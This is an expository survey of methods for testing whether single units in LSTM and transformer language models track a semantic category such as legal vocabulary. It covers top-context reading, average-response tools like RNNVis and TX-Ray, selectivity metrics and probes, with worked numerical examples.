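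Two other word-level studies describe units that respond to related words. Ming and colleagues describe two units in a small Penn Treebank model that respond to verbs like "buy" and "sell", one with positive values and the other with negative. They take this as a sign that the model recognises grammatical function, though the verbs also share a commercial meaning. Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein (2019) averaged values for each word instead of reading top passages. In *TX-Ray*, they describe a unit that focuses on words such as "no" and "but", which they interpret as sensitivity to disagreement.

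The remaining examples are less closely related. Lakretz and colleagues list single-cell findings from earlier work, including a sentiment unit and a character-level unit that tracks the parts of words, but none concerns law. In a bachelor's thesis, Denk (2018) set out to reproduce the sentiment unit and extend the approach to other kinds of meaning, again with a character-level model. Neuronpedia, a website that displays what parts of transformer models respond to, has an entry for GPT-2 Small that peaks on "Court" in passages about court rulings, but nearly all of the strongest examples contain the word itself, so they don't show whether the response is to the word or to law.

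LSTM language models represent the topics of news articles in some form. *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models* (2023) reports that a linear model given an LSTM's hidden state could explain 62 percent of the variation in the topics that a separate topic model had estimated for unseen Associated Press articles. But the linear model used the whole hidden state, so the information about a topic could be spread over hundreds of units. And because most of the single-unit studies were looking for units that track grammar, the lack of a reported legal unit is only weak evidence that none exists.

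### How a short list can mislead

The words at a unit's twenty highest values can be very different from the words in the rest of its range. Suppose legal words make up 1 percent of a corpus of one million words, and the cell state of the invented legal unit follows one bell curve for legal words and another for all other words. The two curves have the same width, but the curve for legal words is centred 1.5 standard deviations higher.

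| Values of the invented unit | Number of words | Share that are legal |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 highest | 20 | About 80% |
| More than 3 standard deviations above the average for other words | 2,000 | 33% |
| More than 2 | 25,600 | 12% |
| More than 1 | 164,000 | 4% |

About sixteen of the top 20 words are legal, so anyone who read only those would call this a legal unit. But of the words where its value exceeds 2 standard deviations, only one in eight is legal (precision), and the words above that level include less than a third of all the legal words (recall). The output weights multiply the unit's value at every word, so values outside the top 20 affect predictions too.

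The passages that most excite a unit are also poor evidence of whether it follows a word, a category or a topic, because the same trial reports could rank highest for all three kinds of unit.

The reader then has to supply a label, and some words on the list may not fit it. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) gives the top ten words for three units of an LSTM translation model trained on United Nations documents. The list for the unit labelled "Month" contains the names of nine months and "presidential". The list for the unit labelled "Negation" includes "no", "not" and "nothing", but also "whether" and "appeal". Those exceptions could be noise, or the units could follow something broader than their labels.

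A unit's label can sometimes be checked with a measurement. *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) describes a unit in a character-level model whose activation was high at the ends of words. The unit might have been recognising a familiar word or predicting a space. Its activation had a correlation of only 0.08 with the model's probability for a space, which counts against the idea that it was predicting one.

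The corpus also limits what these passages can show about a unit. In the caption contexts that Kádár and colleagues list, "court" appears in "tennis court waiting". Photo captions include few reports of trials, so a unit that responded to both tennis courts and law courts would probably look like a tennis unit.

### The same neuron in four corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested how much the corpus matters. BERT is a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once. They used the 768 numbers that represent the sentence in its final layer. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four corpora through the same model, chose neurons at random, and looked at the ten sentences that most activated each.

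The Quora questions that most excited neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from one set of Wikipedia text described events and began with a date. Its top sentences from novels described people taking out or handling small objects, such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list suggested a clear label, but the labels were all different. Across four corpora, the neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

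The annotators did not know whether a set of ten sentences came from a neuron, from a random direction that mixed all 768 numbers, or from a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent for random directions and 14 percent for randomly drawn sentences. So the top sentences usually had something in common, but this was no evidence that the neuron was special, because it was about as common for random directions.

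Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so if one is far along some direction, its neighbours usually are too, and the top ten sentences appear to share a theme. Each corpus also occupies its own region, which explains why the theme changes between corpora. Annotators also contributed to the illusion. The most generous found 1.6 patterns per direction and the strictest found 0.56.

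Their list of patterns includes "Law and legislative bodies", "Law / contracts" and "Legalese", all from the two Wikipedia-based corpora. The paper does not say whether these patterns came from neurons or random directions, but they show how easily the procedure can produce a legal label.

The experiment's findings may not fully apply to LSTMs. An LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which makes single units more likely to stand out from random directions. But an LSTM's state changes gradually through a passage, so neighbouring words can easily fill a top-contexts list with one theme. Repeating the comparison with random directions in a word-level LSTM would show which effect is stronger, but no one appears to have done it.

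A more varied corpus helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from the Pile, a collection of many datasets, and counted how many of those datasets supplied the top contexts for each neuron. Every neuron it examined had top contexts from at least two datasets. A similar check for a legal unit could use court judgments, newspapers and novels. If the top contexts from the novels were also about trials, the legal label would be much better supported.

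Bolukbasi and colleagues also found real patterns when they looked beyond the top ten sentences. They divided each corpus's sentences into five groups, from a neuron's lowest values to its highest, and counted how often each common word occurred in each group. For 1.9 percent of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups in all four corpora. By chance, this would happen in about 1.7 percent of pairs in a single corpus, and in almost none in all four. Some neurons therefore had a consistent relation to particular words, even though their top sentences suggested a different label in each corpus.

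## Measuring a unit's average response to every word

A list of top passages uses only a few of a unit's values. Researchers can use far more by averaging the unit's response to each word over every occurrence of that word, then ranking the words by that average. If the invented legal unit follows legal vocabulary, "court", "verdict" and "plaintiff" should come near the top. Two tools for recurrent networks, RNNVis and TX-Ray, use such averages but define the response differently.

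### The average change at a word

Ming and colleagues built RNNVis around a measure they call the expected response. For a word w and a unit i, it is the mean change in the unit's cell state when the model reads the word:

$$s_i(w) = \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{t:\,w_t = w}\left(c_{t,i} - c_{t-1,i}\right)$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in the text. RNNVis describes each unit by the words with the largest responses in either direction, so a word that lowers the unit's value ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount.

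In the earlier worked example, "judge" raised the legal unit's cell state from 0.20 to 0.90, and "then" lowered it to 0.85. The changes, 0.70 and −0.05, clearly separate the two words. Averaging the cell state itself would have used 0.90 and 0.85, and the words would have looked much the same.

Over a long text, a unit's rises and falls nearly cancel, because they add up to the difference between its last value and its first. If legal words make up 1 percent of the text and raise the unit by 0.50 on average, all other words must lower it by about 0.005 on average. Legal words would therefore stand out on the list, while the many words over which the unit slowly falls would have averages near zero.

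The reason for measuring changes comes from the softmax. If the hidden state starts at zero, its current value is the sum of all the changes so far, so the exponential of any word's score is a product with one factor for each word read:

$$\exp(u_w \cdot h_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(u_w \cdot (h_t - h_{t-1})\big)$$

For LSTMs, however, Ming and colleagues use changes in the cell state. The product does not hold there because the output gate and the tanh function come between the cell state and the score. A large expected response means that a word changes what the unit stores, but the effect on the next prediction may still be small.

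### Grouping units and words together

One of the models was a two-layer LSTM with 600 units per layer, trained on the Penn Treebank, with a test perplexity of 93.5. Ming and colleagues sorted the 600 units in its top layer by their expected response to "he". The units' responses to "she" followed nearly the same pattern, but their responses to "for" followed a very different one. The units at both ends of the ranking responded strongly to both pronouns.

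Reading 600 separate word lists would be slow and would miss patterns that involve several units. Ming and colleagues describe the semantic information in hidden states as "highly distributed", meaning that each word changes almost every unit and each unit can respond strongly to a set of words. They therefore used co-clustering, which groups words and units at the same time. It starts from a table of expected responses, with one row per word and one column per unit. The algorithm summarises each row and column with a few numbers, which places words and units in the same space, and then groups those that lie close together. This pairs each group of words with the units that respond to it most.

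Ming and colleagues describe in detail the word groups from a smaller Penn Treebank model with 200 units per layer, for which they set the number of clusters to ten. One cluster contained prepositions such as "with", "for", "by" and "as". Another contained "would", "could", "should" and "will". A third mixed adjectives, determiners and possessives such as "her" and "its", which all tend to come before nouns. Two separate groups of units had strong links to the prepositions.

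None of these groups is a topic, even though the *Wall Street Journal* has many articles about finance and law. This is weak evidence against topical units, because a division into ten clusters favors the broadest distinctions, and grammatical distinctions apply to every sentence. A legal cluster might appear only in a much finer division.

Ming and colleagues also trained models on a million words of Shakespeare. Clustering grouped "hath", "dost" and "art" with "have", "do" and "are". Most pairs of old and modern forms produced similar responses. The exception was "thou" and "you", which Shakespeare's contemporaries used differently: "thou" was singular and often informal. Because the models were word-level, they could learn these similarities only from how the words were used. In the top layer, fewer units responded strongly to a given word than in the first layer, and the word groups were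 more consistent. The top layer may therefore be the better place to look for a unit for legal words, if one exists.

### TX-Ray: one unit for each word

Rethmeier and colleagues designed TX-Ray to track how units change when a model trains further or meets a new kind of text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a text through the model. At each word, find the single unit with the highest value, and record the word, the unit and the value.
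2. For each unit, collect the words recorded for it and average the values for each word.
3. Divide each average by the sum of the unit's averages. The results add up to one and form the unit's preference distribution.
4. Compare two preference distributions, p and q, for the same unit. They may come from two stages of training or from two texts.

The comparison uses the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_w \left(\sqrt{p_w}-\sqrt{q_w}\right)^2}$$

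The sum covers every word on either list. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no word in common. A unit that never has the highest value gets an empty list, and its distance is undefined.

To illustrate the steps with invented values, suppose a model with only three units reads "the judge told the court the court was full".

| Word read | Legal unit | Second unit | Third unit | Word assigned to |
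|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Second unit |
| judge | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Legal unit |
| told | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | Third unit |
| the | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Legal unit |
| court | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Legal unit |
| the | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Second unit |
| court | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Legal unit |
| was | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Third unit |
| full | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Second unit |

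The legal unit's averages are 0.80 for "court", 0.70 for "the" and 0.50 for "judge". They add up to 2.00, so its preference distribution is 0.40 for "court", 0.35 for "the" and 0.25 for "judge". The values of 0.55 at the third "the" and 0.45 at "was" do not count toward these averages, because another unit was slightly higher each time.

If the same unit's distribution in tennis reports is 0.60 for "court" and 0.40 for "serve", the Hellinger distance between the two distributions is 0.71. If the unit had instead preferred "tribunal" and "magistrate" in the second text, the distance would be 1, the maximum, although those words are much closer in meaning to the first list. The distance compares vocabulary entries, so it treats the two senses of "court" as identical but "tribunal" as completely different from "court".

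### How the lists changed during training

Rethmeier and colleagues trained a one-layer LSTM language model with 1,500 units on WikiText-2 for 50 epochs, or passes through the training text. They ran the first 400,000 words of the corpus through the model as saved after epochs 1, 48 and 49. Of the 1,500 units, 544 had preferred words at both epochs 1 and 48, and 1,335 had them at both epochs 48 and 49. The average length of a unit's list of preferred words fell from about 945 words at epoch 1 to 525 at epoch 48 and 519 at epoch 49. The Hellinger distances between epochs 48 and 49 were on average 99.92 percent smaller than those between epochs 1 and 48, so the lists had almost stopped changing.

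Late in training, more units had preferred words, and each had fewer of them. The shorter lists are partly a result of the method, because TX-Ray assigns each word in the text to exactly one unit, and dividing the same text among more units tends to leave fewer words for each. The rest of the change could be a sign of specialisation.

The average list lengths also don't fit the procedure. A text of 400,000 words can produce at most 400,000 list entries, which is an average of 735 per unit for 544 units and 300 per unit for 1,335. The published averages are well above both limits, so they must come from more text or a different way of counting than the paper describes. The direction of the change is therefore more useful than its size.

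Rethmeier and colleagues also added up the highest values separately for nouns, prepositions and other parts of speech. After only one epoch, each part of speech's share of the total was close to its share of the words in the corpus, which they took as a sign that the model learns parts of speech early. But each word in the text adds one highest value to the total for its part of speech, so if those values are all of similar size, the shares will match the word frequencies in any network, even an untrained one.

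### Four units up close

Unit 38 was among the ten units that changed least between epochs 1 and 48. It seems to follow one word, since the paper's plot of its preferred words shows only "with" at all three epochs. Unit 296 was among the ten that changed most. Its preferred word was "condition" at epoch 1, but by epoch 48 it preferred words such as "goals", "he" and "leadership", which have no obvious theme.

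Rethmeier and colleagues interpret unit 1360 as sensitive to disagreement. Before training the model on any film reviews, they compared the unit's word preferences on WikiText-2 with its preferences on reviews from IMDB. "No" appeared on both lists of preferred words, and "but" appeared on the IMDB list. However, "dorothy" and "shots", which have nothing to do with disagreement, also had high values on the IMDB list, so the label fits only part of it.

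Of the four units, unit 877 comes closest to following a semantic category. Rethmeier and colleagues describe the words it preferred on the film reviews before fine-tuning as noticeably related to war. The plotted words include "army", "general" and "intelligence", but also "birth", "machine" and "somebody". After the model was fine-tuned to recognise whether a review was positive or negative, the unit's list grew from nine words to fifteen and came to include terms typical of film reviews.

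The evidence for a war unit is weak. "General" and "intelligence" have military senses, but film reviewers also write "in general" and complain that a film insults their intelligence. A list of nine words without their contexts doesn't show which sense raised the unit's value. It also doesn't show how the unit responded to "soldier" or "battle" when another unit had a higher value.

### What fine-tuning and pruning changed

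Before fine-tuning, 1,323 of the 1,500 units had preferred words on both WikiText-2 and the film reviews. To fine-tune the model, Rethmeier and colleagues added a small classifier that reads the hidden state at the end of each review. They trained it together with the LSTM but kept the embeddings fixed. They stopped training at a test F1 score of about 80 percent (F1 combines precision and recall).

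After fine-tuning, only 675 units still had preferred words. Another 85 had gained them, and the remaining 740 had none. The lists for the 85 new units varied widely. Unit 200 had 141 words, including "great", "superb" and "famous", while unit 372 had only "walter". Rethmeier and colleagues suggest that unit 372 detects reviews of *Breaking Bad*, whose main character is called Walter. But many actors and characters have that name, so the word alone isn't enough to identify the show.

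They then tested the lists by pruning (removing) units from the fine-tuned model. Changes in F1 are relative to the original score, so a fall from 80 to 77 counts as −3.75 percent.

| Units removed | Share of the sum of highest values | Change on training reviews | Change on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 740 with no preferred words | 0% | +3.65% | +2.80% |
| 20 least active with preferred words | 0.004% | −3.79% | 0% |
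| 20 most active | 83.12% | −4.99% | −1.43% |
| 85 that gained preferred words | 3.006% | −3.71% | −3.87% |

Rethmeier and colleagues conclude that the 740 units mainly added noise, and that the 20 least active ones, which all had one-word lists, had fitted details of the training reviews. The 85 new units mattered on both sets of reviews, perhaps because no other units had learned the same things.

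The table is also evidence against using the lists to judge a unit's importance. The 20 most active units account for 83 percent of the sum of highest values, but removing them worsened the score on the test reviews by only 1.43 percent. Removing the 85 new units, which account for 3 percent of the sum, worsened it by more than twice as much. A unit with an empty list can still be active, since its list would be empty if it always came second. Removing the 740 units changed the scores, so at least some of them contributed.

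These four experiments didn't include random sets of units of the same sizes for comparison, so it is unclear how much of each change came from the choice of units. They also measured how well the model judged reviews, which gives little evidence about which units a language model needs to predict words about war or law. The improvement from pruning may not be general. In *Understanding and Analyzing Model Robustness and Knowledge-Transfer in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2024), written for a master's degree, Saxena, one of TX-Ray's designers, applied similar pruning to translation models trained on very little data. The models performed worse, showed no sign of better generalisation, and forgot more of what they had learned earlier.

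### Frequent words and rare words

How much a common word distorts a unit's list depends on the average's denominator. TX-Ray divides by the number of times the word was assigned to that unit. Any of the thousands of occurrences of "the" could be assigned to a given unit, and one assignment is enough to put the word on the unit's list. In the worked example, "the" was assigned to the legal unit in only one of its three occurrences but still received a larger share than "judge", which was assigned to it every time.

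*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar average for transformers but divides by the number of words in the whole corpus. A unit's score for a word is therefore its mean response to the word multiplied by the word's frequency. Suppose that "the" makes up 5 percent of the text and has a mean response of 0.1, while "verdict" makes up 1 word in 100,000 and has a mean response of 0.9. Then "the" scores more than 500 times as high as "verdict".

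RNNVis divides by the number of times the word occurs, which removes the effect of frequency but leaves the averages for rare words unreliable. Ming and colleagues estimated the responses in their language-model case study on the Penn Treebank's test text, which has about 82,000 words for a vocabulary of 10,000, so many words occur only a few times. Suppose 2,000 words occur four times each, none has any real effect on a unit, and the changes at a given word have a standard deviation of 0.4. Each average then has a typical error of 0.2, and the largest of the 2,000 will be around 0.7 by chance. A word with no real effect would then rank above "court" if the real expected response to "court" were 0.5.

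One remedy is to split a word's occurrences into two halves and average each half separately. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) uses this to measure differences between words' average representations. Because the two averages have independent errors, their product equals the square of the true value on average, whereas squaring a single average overestimates it. In simulations, the estimate stayed accurate even when the variation between contexts was fifty times the variation between words and word classes. For a legal unit, a researcher could rank words using one half of their occurrences and check whether the same words rank highest in the other half.

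Takahashi and colleagues also tried to measure whether the words on a unit's list are related in meaning. They took the words with the highest averages, compared the embeddings of every pair, and calculated the spread of the similarities. They interpret a narrow spread as a sign that the unit responds to one area of meaning. But the spread would also be narrow if every pair were equally unrelated. Telling the two cases apart also requires the average similarity, which would be high for "court", "judge" and "verdict" and low for a random list.

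### What an average hides

An average gives each word one value per unit, whatever the context. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an earlier model built from LSTMs, one fixed vector per word could account for, on average, less than 5 percent of the variation in the word's representations across contexts. This figure, which is corrected for the general similarity of all the vectors, is for whole vectors, so some individual units may depend less on context.

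Ming and colleagues give an example from a network with 50 gated recurrent units, trained to recognise positive and negative reviews. In "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful", "though" changed the values of the units associated with negative words much more than it did when the two halves of the sentence were swapped. An average over both sentences would hide this difference.

The same problem affects ambiguous legal words. If a unit responds to "court" at 0.8 in trial reports and at 0 in tennis reports, and both uses are equally common in the corpus, its average response to the word is 0.4. A unit that responds at 0.4 to every "court" has the same average. RNNVis can partly reveal the difference because it also shows the range of a unit's responses to each word, which would be wide for the first unit and narrow for the second.

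A unit that tracks the legal topic can produce a list of legal words, a harder problem that displaying the range does not solve. Suppose a unit's value is 0.8 throughout every legal article and 0 everywhere else, and 5 percent of articles are legal. "The" is about equally common in all articles, so the unit's average value at "the" is 0.04. With the word frequencies from the earlier example, 84 percent of the occurrences of "plaintiff" are in legal articles, so its average is 0.67. Legal words would fill the top of the list, although the unit responds no more to "plaintiff" than to any other word in the same article.

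## Testing units against labelled categories

A unit's top passages and average responses can suggest that it responds to legal vocabulary, but testing this requires identifying the legal words in a text independently of the unit. Researchers then start from a category and look for units that match it, which Sajjad and colleagues call "neuron search".

The labels can come from a word list or a tagged corpus. A word list is quick to make, but it marks every "court" as legal, including tennis courts. In a tagged corpus, a person or a program labels each occurrence in its sentence, so the two kinds of court can get different labels. Both sources give a one or a zero for every word of the text, to compare with the unit's value at that word. (The mutual-information comparison by Kádár and colleagues also scored units against labels, but the labels were grammatical.)

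### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a text has 100,000 words, of which 1,000 are legal, and the invented legal unit "fires" whenever its value is above some threshold.

| | Unit fires | Unit doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal words | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Other words | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

Recall is the share of legal words on which the unit fires, here 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of other words on which it fires, here 5 percent. Precision is the share of the unit's firings that fall on legal words, here 800 of 5,750, or 14 percent.

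Precision is low because legal words are rare. If π is the share of words that are legal, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

If the text had only 100 legal words, precision would fall to 1.6 percent at the same recall and false-alarm rate. With the original 1,000 legal words, the unit could reach 80 percent precision only if it fired on no more than 200 of the 99,000 other words, a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent.

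Several other measures combine these counts, and they give very different impressions of the same unit:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented unit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all words on which firing and label agree | 95% |
| Class-conditional selectivity | Difference between the mean values for legal and other words, divided by their sum | 0.88 |
| Informedness | Recall minus false-alarm rate | 0.75 |
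| Correlation | Pearson correlation between firing and label | 0.32 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall, divided by precision plus recall | 0.24 |
| Intersection over union | Hits divided by all words that are legal or make the unit fire | 0.13 |

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures, since a unit that never fired would score 99 percent. The class-conditional score, calculated here with 1 for firing and 0 for not firing, also overstates how well a unit follows its category. If it is calculated from an LSTM's hidden values instead, which can be negative, the two means can nearly cancel in the denominator and make the score enormous.

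Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that the choice of measure affects whether a unit appears to detect an object. Earlier work had called a unit in an image network an object detector if more than 75 percent of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of object. When Gale and colleagues tested units in the network AlexNet on all the images, the most selective units missed many examples of their object, had many false alarms, or both.

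They contrast these with units that Bowers and colleagues had found in recurrent networks trained to recall lists of words. Some of those units separated one letter or word perfectly, with every value for it higher than every value for anything else. The units appeared only when the network had to hold several words at once, not when it learned words one at a time. A language model also has to keep track of several things, but it doesn't have to recall a list exactly, so such units may be less useful to it.

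### Measures without a threshold

The counts above depend on where the researcher sets the threshold. Two common measures use the whole ranking of words by unit value instead.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen legal word has a higher value than a randomly chosen other word, with ties counted as half. A useless unit scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Average precision is the mean of the precision values calculated at each legal word, going down the ranking. A useless unit scores about 0.01 here, the share of legal words in the text.

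If a unit ranks six words in the order "the", "judge", "court", "of", "in", "was", precision is 1/2 at "judge" and 2/3 at "court", so average precision is 0.58. A legal word outranks a non-legal word in six of the eight possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

For the invented unit, the difference is much larger. If its values for legal and other words follow two bell curves of equal width, a recall of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent imply an AUROC of 0.96 but an average precision of only about 0.47. Because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare legal words are, it is convenient for comparing categories of different sizes, but it can also make a unit with many false alarms look almost perfect.

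In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures by damaging the labels and checking whether the scores fell. One test makes the category too narrow by removing the label from a random half of the words that have it. The other makes the category too broad by adding the label to random words until twice as many have it.

Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 1,000 legal words. If 500 of them lose their labels, its F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Its AUROC falls only to 0.9975, because the 500 words are a tiny part of the 99,500 that now count as non-legal. Across real neurons in image and language models, removing labels lowered F1 noticeably in 94 percent of cases, but lowered AUROC in only 53 percent. (This is AUROC with unit values as the score and labels as the truth, which Oikarinen and colleagues call "inverse AUC".)

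Precision has the opposite weakness. Adding labels can only turn false alarms into hits, so precision never fell in the second test. Reading a unit's top passages has the same weakness, because it amounts to judging precision at a very high threshold. If nearly all the passages fit "legal", at least as many fit "formal language".

F1, intersection over union and correlation passed both tests. Average precision passed on real neurons but narrowly missed the required score in simulations. Oikarinen and colleagues then took neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, and checked how reliably each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81, AUROC 0.76 and average precision 0.69. Correlation or F1 would therefore be a better main measure than AUROC for a legal unit. Reporting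 recall and precision separately would show what kind of mistake the unit makes.

### Semantic entropy: a measure without labels

Labelling takes work, and it limits the search to categories that someone thought of in advance. Takahashi and colleagues avoid it with semantic entropy, which they use to compare units in different transformers. It puts a number on the spread of embedding similarities among the words selected for each unit. They sort the similarities into 1,000 bins, weighting each pair by the product of its two words' frequencies. If $p_i$ is the share of the total weight in bin i, the semantic entropy is:

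$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The result is 0 if all the weight is in one bin and about 10 if it is spread evenly over all of them. Units in ordinary transformers averaged 4.3 to 4.4. The average was between 3.0 and 3.7 in most layers of transformers that keep only the 64 largest values in a layer.

A low semantic entropy doesn't establish that a unit follows a category. A unit that responds only to "court" has an entropy of 0, because the only pair is the word with itself. Weighting pairs by word frequency can also bring the entropy close to 0. If the selected words are "the", at 5 percent of the text, and "verdict", at 1 word in 100,000, the pair of "the" with itself has 99.96 percent of the weight. Because embeddings place words from similar contexts close together, a narrow spread could also reflect a shared topic rather than a shared meaning. Semantic entropy is more useful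 for choosing which of several hundred units to test with labels than as a test itself.

### Probes that rank units

All these measures score one unit at a time, so they can miss a category that is spread over many units. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict labels from unit values, can use a whole layer. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues used the probe's weights to find the units that matter most for each label. The procedure has four steps:

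1. Run a tagged text through the trained model and record the vector of unit values $z_i$ at each word, along with the word's tag $l_i$.
2. Train a logistic regression classifier to predict the tag from the vector.
3. For each tag, sort the units by the absolute size of their weights. The units at the top that together hold 25 percent of the total weight count as salient for that tag.
4. Check the ranking by setting most units to zero in the classifier's input and testing it again.

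The classifier minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is small when the classifier gives the correct tags high probability. The others penalise large weights, and they affect how many units the probe appears to find. Suppose two units carry identical information about law and their weights have to add up to 1. The $\lambda_1$ penalty is the same however the weight is divided, so the classifier may use only one of them. The $\lambda_2$ penalty is 1 if one unit has all the weight but 0.5 if they share it equally, so it favours using both. Elastic-net regularisation combines the two penalties as a compromise, and Dalvi and colleagues set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.00001.

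The size of a weight also depends on the scale of the unit's values. If one unit varies half as much as another, it needs twice the weight to have the same effect. Sajjad and colleagues recommend rescaling all units to the same spread before training a probe.

Dalvi and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of LSTM. The translation models had two layers that read each sentence in both directions, while the language models read only from left to right. The English–French models and the matching language models learned from United Nations documents. These are the results for English semantic tags, which mark types of meaning such as location:

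| Units available to the classifier | Translation LSTM | Language-model LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.1% | 86.0% |
| Top 10%, the rest set to zero | 51.5% | 49.7% |
| Bottom 10%, the rest set to zero | 16.3% | 21.9% |
| Top 10%, classifier retrained | 85.6% | 78.9% |
| Bottom 10%, classifier retrained | 73.4% | 67.8% |

The top units did much better than the bottom ones, so the ranking was informative. But after retraining, even the bottom 10 percent of language-model units gave 67.8 percent accuracy, so information about the tags was widely spread.

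The baseline matters more for a legal unit. Giving each word its most frequent tag was correct 84.2 percent of the time. With every unit available, the language-model probe beat this by only 1.8 percentage points, so most of its predictions could have come from the identity of the current word, with little use of context.

Some tags needed far fewer units than others. In the translation models, a couple of units were salient for months of the year, while nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen. Locations were also spread over many units. Dalvi and colleagues attribute this to whether a class is closed, with a short, fixed list of members, or open. Legal vocabulary is an open class, so it would probably need many units. Dalvi and colleagues didn't test a legal tag, although United Nations documents contain plenty of legal language. They also counted salient units only in the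 translation models.

The language models seemed to concentrate information in fewer units than the translation models did. After retraining, the top 10 percent of units beat the bottom 10 percent by an average of 25.5 points in the language models and 12.8 points in the translation models. Dalvi and colleagues caution that this might be because the language models read in one direction and the translation models in two. The difference also comes entirely from part-of-speech tags, since the gap for semantic tags was 11.1 points in the language model and 12.2 in the translation model.

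They also looked for important units without using labels. They trained several models on different data and found units in one model whose values correlated strongly with those of a unit in another. The best-matched units tracked a word's position in the sentence, and others followed conjunctions, determiners and punctuation. Some LSTM units therefore recur across models, but none of those reported follows a topic.

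### What whole layers encode

Qian and colleagues used a similar probe on word-level LSTM language models in 16 languages, but gave it all 64 values from one component at a time. The probe predicted parts of speech, grammatical roles and features such as case and gender. The input and forget gates generally gave the best results, and the cell state gave the worst. A search for legal units that covers only cell states and hidden states might therefore miss the part of the LSTM where category information is easiest to read. But the labels were all grammatical, and the models started from ready-made word embeddings, so some of the information may not have come from training on next-word prediction.

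The same probe could partly recover a word's part of speech from the model's state at neighbouring words, though less accurately at greater distances. So a state carries information about the surrounding words as well as the current one. If a unit that follows legal words has a high value at "the" in "the judge", that value could reflect an expected legal word rather than be a false alarm.

Derby, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Representation of Word Meaning in the Intermediate Projection Layer*, compared an LSTM's activity with human knowledge of word meaning. They took 100 sentences for each word, recorded 1,024 values from the first layer just after the model read the word, and averaged them across the sentences. For pairs of words, they then compared the similarity of these averages with human ratings.

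The averages matched ratings of similarity better than ratings of relatedness. "Coffee" and "tea" are similar because they are the same kind of thing, while "coffee" and "cup" are only related. The result suggests that the layer reflects categories more than topical associations, although the correlation with similarity ratings was only 0.30.

Values recorded just before the word also had a correlation of 0.21 with human similarity ratings. In another test, a classifier predicted properties that people had listed for each word, such as being green or growing on trees. It did better with the values from before the word than with those from after it. The model had not yet read the word when the earlier values were recorded, so the information in them about the word must have come from the context.

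This model was only partly word-level. Derby, Miller and Devereux (2020) describe it in *Analysing Word Representation in the Input and Output Layers* as reading characters but predicting whole words from a vocabulary of 800,000. Each LSTM layer had 8,192 units, which the model compressed to 1,024 values, so the values in the 2018 study were mixtures of units. Those values show that an LSTM can encode meaning in a way that partly matches human judgments, but not that any single unit does so.

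### Searching many units for one match

If a researcher tests 650 units and reports the best, that unit may score well only by chance. Suppose the test takes a unit's average value for each of 20 legal words and compares these with its averages for thousands of other words. Even if no unit has any relation to law, a typical AUROC will differ from 0.5 by about 0.06, and the best of 650 independent units will reach about 0.70.

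A longer text helps less than it seems to, because legal words cluster. If all 1,000 legal words come from ten trial reports, and a unit's value hardly changes within an article, the number of independent observations is closer to ten than to 1,000. The best unit could then reach an AUROC of about 0.78 by chance.

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring a label on data that were not used to choose it. For a legal unit, this means choosing the unit, the direction of its response and the threshold on one set of articles, then measuring recall and precision on another. Splitting the text by word instead of by article would put parts of the same trial report in both sets. The researcher can also repeat the whole search many times, shuffling the legal labels among articles each time, to see how high the best score gets by chance.

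### Familiar words, nouns and rare words

Separate articles still share vocabulary. A probe trained on "court", "judge" and "verdict" with the label "legal" can memorise those words and label them correctly in a new article without learning anything about law. Qian and colleagues split their text at random by occurrence, so most of the common words would have appeared in both parts. A stricter test leaves some words, such as "tribunal" and "magistrate", out of training entirely and checks whether the probe labels them correctly.

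Researchers can measure memorisation with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label. A probe can only do well on this task by memorising the labels. If a probe scores 95 percent on legal labels and 90 percent on random ones, its high score on the legal labels is little evidence that the language model represents a legal category.

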